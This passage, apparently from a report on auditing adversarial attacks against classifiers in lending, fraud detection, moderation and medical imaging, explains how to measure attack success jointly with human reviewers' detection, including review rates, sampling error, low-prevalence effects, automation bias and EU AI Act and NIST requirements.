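| Loan applications | Credit officer | The altered form | Share of records whose outcome flips | Norm weighted by each field's importance | No |
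| Payment fraud | Fraud investigator | The payment, if the software holds it | Attack success rate at the real threshold | Number of altered fields that investigators check | No |
| Altered photographs and digits | Dataset owner or moderator | The altered image, sometimes with its original or reference images | None | Detection and false-alarm rates | Yes, computer science students |
| Cat photographs and voice recordings | Moderator or bank investigator | The altered file | Confidence kept after compression; classifier accuracy | Software detection; human ratings | Yes, survey volunteers and crowdworkers |
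| Face classifier | Nobody specified | A redrawn face | Adversarial power | Discriminator score; size of the edit | Only the researchers |
| Misinformation | Moderator, then the public | The altered text | Share of decisions changed | Similarity to the original in meaning and characters | Yes, in follow-up studies, but no moderators |
| Mammograms | Radiologist | The altered scan | Attack success rate | Detection and false-alarm rates | Yes, five radiologists |
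| Passport photographs | Passport officer | The photograph beside the applicant | Share of morphs that match both people | Acceptance, detection and false-alarm rates | Yes, students and professionals |

The stealth measures for loans, payments and misinformation all depend on how far the altered input is from the original, but in most of these systems the reviewer never sees the original. The advantage of these measures is their low cost, because a program can calculate thousands of distances and no one has to be paid.

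The researchers who attacked loan and payment models measured efficacy in detail but asked nobody to judge a record. Liu and colleagues consulted people but didn't report attack success rates. Zhou and colleagues measured both efficacy and stealth, with suitable reviewers, but didn't link the two results for each image. The organisers of CheckThat! 2024 came closest to a joint result, because their judges saw only texts that had already changed the classifier's decision. However, the judges assessed meaning rather than whether a text looked tampered with.

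Cartella and colleagues argue that engineers should make each layer of a system secure without relying on the others. That is a good reason to test the classifier alone and report efficacy separately. But a bank deciding whether to hire more investigators also needs to know how well the classifier and the investigators work together.

### From upload to decision

The auditor can start by writing down the path an input takes. For example, on an online marketplace that uses a classifier to keep out photographs of banned goods, a seller uploads a photograph, the site compresses it, and the classifier scores it. The site publishes every listing that scores below the threshold and blocks the rest. Moderators check some of the published listings and any blocked listing whose seller appeals. The description should also include what a moderator sees (perhaps the classifier's score or the seller's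 history), how long a check takes, and what happens after a flag.

The site compresses photographs before classifying them, so an altered photograph counts as a success only if it fools the classifier after compression. Moderators also see the compressed version, so the audit's reviewers should judge that version.

The auditor then chooses several budgets, ranging from one at which hardly anyone should notice the alterations to one at which nearly everyone should, so that the most dangerous setting probably lies in between. A budget can be a norm or a count, such as the number of altered fields that officers check on a loan form or the number of replaced words in a social media post. Photo filters need a separate test, because they change too much of the picture to fit within an ordinary pixel budget.

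To measure efficacy, the auditor uses the marketplace's actual threshold both during the attack's search and when counting successes, and keeps failed searches in the denominator. Panebianco and colleagues report that Square Attack failed on 13 of 150 photographs, so its success rate before compression was 91%, not 100%.

The same altered photographs then go to reviewers, mixed with unaltered ones that the site has compressed in the same way. The best reviewers are the marketplace's own moderators, working on their normal screens and at their normal pace. If their time is scarce, other people could do a first round and the moderators could judge only the budgets that look most dangerous. Display size also matters. For their questionnaire, Liu and colleagues shrank large photographs to 200 by 200 pixels, which could make noise harder to see, and enlarged thumbnails to four times their size,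 which could make it easier to see.

The auditor should decide what counts as a flag before seeing any answers. In the survey by Panebianco and colleagues, a rating of 2 meant "Visible but could fool some people". About 9% of the ratings for Square Attack were 0 or 1, which counted as passes, and more than half were 3. Counting 2s as passes too could have raised the pass rate from 9% to almost 50%.

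Reviewers shouldn't see the same photograph at several budgets, because they would learn to recognise it. The reading study in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* avoided this problem. Ten radiologists read the same 720 breast exams, but the researchers blurred each exam by a different amount for each radiologist. The marketplace's auditor could divide the moderators into four groups. Each group would see 200 photographs once, with 50 unaltered and 50 at each of three budgets. Adding 400 other unaltered photographs would reduce the share of altered ones from 75% to 25%.

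If each version receives one judgement, the result might look like this:

| Largest change to a pixel | Fool the classifier | Of those, flagged by moderators | Pass both | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 80 of 200 | 8 | 72 | 36% |
| 8/255 | 140 of 200 | 56 | 84 | 42% |
| 16/255 | 180 of 200 | 144 | 36 | 18% |

The report should also give the false-alarm rate. If the moderators flagged 16 of the 200 unaltered versions, it would be 8%.

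An attacker who knows about the moderators would choose the middle budget, so the auditor can report 42% as the headline result. The auditor should still repeat the test at that budget on new photographs. The highest of several uncertain figures tends to be too high, because chance may have helped make it the highest.

The separate counts should appear beside the joint rate. Przybyła and colleagues likewise note that readers can interpret the three parts of the BODEGA score separately.

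### Why two averages can't be multiplied

An auditor can't simply multiply the efficacy from one study by the share of inputs that went undetected in another, because heavier alterations tend to raise both efficacy and the detection rate.

Suppose an attack makes light changes to 100 photographs and heavy changes to another 100:

| | Fool the classifier | Flagged by reviewers | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
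| Lightly altered | 30% | 10% | 27 of 100 |
| Heavily altered | 90% | 80% | 18 of 100 |
| All 200 | 60% | 45% | 45 of 200 (22.5%) |

Multiplying the two averages gives 60% × 55% = 33%, nearly one and a half times the true 22.5%. The product is too high because most of the classifier's errors are on heavily altered photographs, and reviewers catch most of those.

The size of the error has an exact formula. If e is an input's chance of fooling the classifier and d its chance of being flagged, and the two outcomes are independent for any one input, then

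joint success rate = average e × (1 − average d) − covariance of e and d

The covariance is positive when inputs with high e also tend to have high d. Here it is 0.105, which accounts for the whole gap between 33% and 22.5%. It can also be negative, for example when reviewers mostly flag clumsy alterations that don't fool the classifier. Multiplying the averages then makes the system look safer than it is.

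The auditor can avoid this problem by calculating the detection rate only for the inputs that fooled the classifier. In this example, 120 photographs fool it and reviewers flag 75 of them (62.5%). Multiplying 60% by the remaining 37.5% gives the correct 22.5%. An auditor with little money for reviewers can therefore show them only successful alterations and unaltered inputs.

### When people review only some inputs

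So far, reviewers have checked everything that the classifier accepts. Few organisations can afford that. If r is the review rate, the share of accepted inputs that a person also checks, then

overall success = efficacy × (1 − r × detection rate)

The detection rate again covers only the inputs that fooled the classifier. The next table shows the formula's results for the strong attack (90% efficacy, 60% detection) and the gentle attack (50% efficacy, 10% detection) from the opening section.

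| Review rate | Strong attack | Gentle attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 5% | 87.3% | 49.75% |
| 50% | 63% | 47.5% |
| 82% | 45.7% | 45.9% |
| 100% | 36% | 45% |

The gentle attack is the greater threat only if people review more than about 82% of accepted inputs. To calculate this break-even rate, multiply each attack's efficacy by its detection rate, then divide the difference in efficacy by the difference between those products, which gives 0.40 ÷ (0.54 − 0.05) = 0.816. Most fraud teams and moderators review a far smaller share, so the strong attack is the greater threat to them, even though it is easier to spot.

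An auditor can also use the review rate to decide how much to spend on measuring stealth. Suppose the true detection rate for the strong attack is 40% instead of 60%. With full review, the attack's overall success rises from 36% to 54%. With 5% review, it rises only from 87.3% to 88.2%, so the auditor might do better to spend the money on a stronger search for alterations. If the review rate is unknown or likely to change, the auditor can report efficacy and detection separately, or plot a Pareto front, and let each organisation apply its own review rate.

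The formula assumes that people randomly choose which accepted inputs to review. Many teams instead start with those the classifier scored as most suspicious. A bank might review 30% of payments just below the threshold and 1% of the rest. An attack that stops as soon as a payment's score falls below the threshold would then face 30 times as much review as one that keeps lowering the score well past it. The auditor can estimate a separate r for each attack from the scores of its altered inputs.

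The formula also leaves out inputs that the classifier rejects but a person later clears. Suppose people review every rejected input and clear 20% of the altered ones. The classifier had stopped half of the gentle attack's inputs, so that attack gains ten percentage points and rises to 59.75% at a 5% review rate. The strong attack gains only two points. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal these extra successes, because they are the operators' mistakes.

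The formula also omits false alarms, which help determine how much review an organisation can sustain. If the marketplace accepts a million listings a day, and moderators review 5% of them and wrongly flag 8% of the honest ones they review, they will flag about 4,000 honest listings a day.

The formula also ignores timing, repeated attempts and how much each fraud is worth. A moderator who removes a false post after a day may be too late to stop it spreading. A fraudster whose payments each have a 5% chance of success has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, unless a flag leads the bank to block the account first.

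### Sampling error and repeated reviewers

A joint success rate of 36% from 200 independent inputs has a margin of error of 6.7 percentage points at the usual 95% level:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 200) = 0.067

The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 29% to 43%. If the auditor ran a similar test of the gentle attack on another 200 inputs, the 9-point difference between 36% and 45% would have a margin of error of 9.6 points, so the auditor couldn't say with confidence which attack was worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 9-point difference, the auditor would need about 460 inputs per attack.

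Using the same originals for both attacks can reduce the number of originals needed. Suppose that, of 200 originals, 60 pass both checks under both attacks, 30 pass only with the gentle alteration and 12 pass only with the strong one. The joint rates are still 45% and 36%, but the margin of error on the 9-point difference falls to 6.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This works because some originals are easy for both attacks and others are hard for both.

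These calculations treat every judgement as independent, but one suspicious reviewer may flag many inputs. Statisticians allow for this with a *design effect*, which for reviewers with equal workloads is

1 + (judgements per reviewer − 1) × correlation between one reviewer's judgements

Even a weak correlation widens the margin considerably when each reviewer judges many inputs. If ten reviewers judge 20 inputs each and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The 200 judgements then carry about as much information as 103 independent ones, and the margin grows from 6.7 to 9.3 points.

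When a study has very few reviewers, the differences between them can be the largest source of uncertainty in its results. The five radiologists in Zhou's study each judged roughly 200 altered images and detected 46% on average before training. Their detection rates varied so much that, if they were a random sample of breast radiologists, the margin of error on that average would be about 20 percentage points, and showing them more images would hardly reduce it.

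A hospital that wants to know only how its own five radiologists perform has an easier task, since it doesn't need to generalise to anyone else. It can test all five and report each one's results.

### People miss rare targets more often

A quarter or half of the inputs in an audit may be altered, whereas in ordinary work the share might be one in 100,000. Reviewers may behave differently when they hardly ever find anything. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) were the first researchers in visual cognition to explore this problem, and found that people become much more likely to miss targets as the targets become rarer.

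Later research supports the finding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of trials. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible, and targets are very rare in both jobs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

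Much of the effect seems to come from people becoming less ready to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people report fewer real targets and make fewer false alarms. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there.

Suppose reviewers in an audit catch 60% of the strong attack's successful alterations and flag 10% of unaltered inputs, which gives a d′ of 1.53. If they are more cautious in ordinary work and flag only 1% of unaltered inputs, but their d′ stays the same, they catch only 21% of the successful alterations. With full review, the strong attack's overall success therefore rises from 36% to 71%.

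Reviewers had flagged the gentle attack's successful alterations at the same 10% rate as unaltered inputs, so its detection rate falls to 1% and its overall success rises from 45% to 49.5%. The strong attack is now the greater threat even when people review every input. An audit with many altered inputs could therefore measure each reviewer's ability correctly and still rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

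The true fall in detection might be larger, because people searching for rare targets also look at fewer of the objects in each picture, which could lower d′ itself. It might also be smaller. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a lesion-search task in which making targets rarer didn't increase misses, even among novices. Its researchers suggest the task may have been too easy. If so, rarity may matter less for alterations that are obvious at a glance, such as a bright square stamped on a photograph.

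Most of these experiments asked people to find an object such as a weapon or a tumour, and judging whether a whole image is genuine may work differently. People may not always be less suspicious when fakes are rare. One of Zhou's radiologists doubted more of the real mammograms when the set contained no fakes, but that set came first, so practice may explain the difference.

Asking reviewers to rate their suspicion on a scale, instead of answering yes or no, helps the auditor estimate the effect. The auditor can then calculate the detection rate at the organisation's actual false-alarm rate. A more direct test would insert altered inputs into ordinary work at a rate of, say, 1%. Reviewing 200 altered inputs would then take 20,000 reviews, or about 56 hours at ten seconds each. A marketplace could probably do this, but a hospital would first need a reliable way to prevent an altered scan from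 affecting a patient's treatment.

Organisations can't easily train people to stop missing rare targets. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. This remedy gave people short bursts of trials with many targets and told them whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, so an auditor who tests such a remedy should measure both detections and false alarms.

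### When reviewers see the classifier's decision

The classifier's output may also influence the reviewer. If an attack makes the classifier label a photograph "safe, 98%", a moderator who sees that label may look at the photograph less carefully. Psychologists call this over-reliance on software *automation bias*. None of the human studies in the opening table appears to have shown reviewers the audited classifier's decision, so they don't measure how much seeing it would affect their detection of altered inputs.

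The opposite could also happen, because a decision that plainly contradicts the picture, such as "healthy" beside an obvious tumour, may prompt a closer look. Showing the classifier's decision could therefore raise the detection rate for one attack and lower it for another.

An auditor can test this by randomly dividing the reviewers into two groups and showing only one of them the classifier's decision. If reviewers detect the strong attack 60% of the time without the decision and 40% with it, the attack's overall success under full review is 36% without the decision and 54% with it. The second figure is the right one to report if operators see the decision in their normal work. Reviewers who see decisions should also see them for unaltered inputs, including the classifier's ordinary errors. Otherwise, they may learn that a wrong decision always means tampering.

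### The EU AI Act and NIST's guidance

European law requires robustness testing only in general terms. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as judging a person's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, which lists existing EU product-safety laws. The loan classifiers in the opening table would probably fall under these rules, but the payment classifiers might not, because Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

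Article 15 explicitly covers adversarial examples. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it requires security measures to address, where appropriate, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The definition doesn't require the alteration to be small or hard to notice, so it also covers conspicuous attacks. The European Commission's non-binding summary on its *Article 15* page adds that technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. This gives auditors some grounds to test the operators as well as the classifier, but doesn't require it.

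The article doesn't set an attack success rate, a perturbation budget or a measure of stealth. Under its second paragraph, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions and aim to inform that work. If the methods rely only on norm budgets, a company could pass the test without showing any altered inputs to the people who will oversee its system.

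Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that those people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias. It belongs to the same group of requirements as Article 15 and takes effect on the same dates. But it doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require a test with altered inputs. A provider could therefore address robustness under Article 15 and human oversight under Article 14 without measuring a joint success rate.

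In the United States, NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, is voluntary. It classifies attacks and defences and defines the field's terms, which can help an auditor describe what an attacker wants, knows and can change. It doesn't set a pass mark for robustness or a standard measure of stealth against human reviewers. An organisation that wants the joint rate measured will have to specify it when commissioning the audit, along with the review rate, the false-alarm rate and the kind of reviewers to use.
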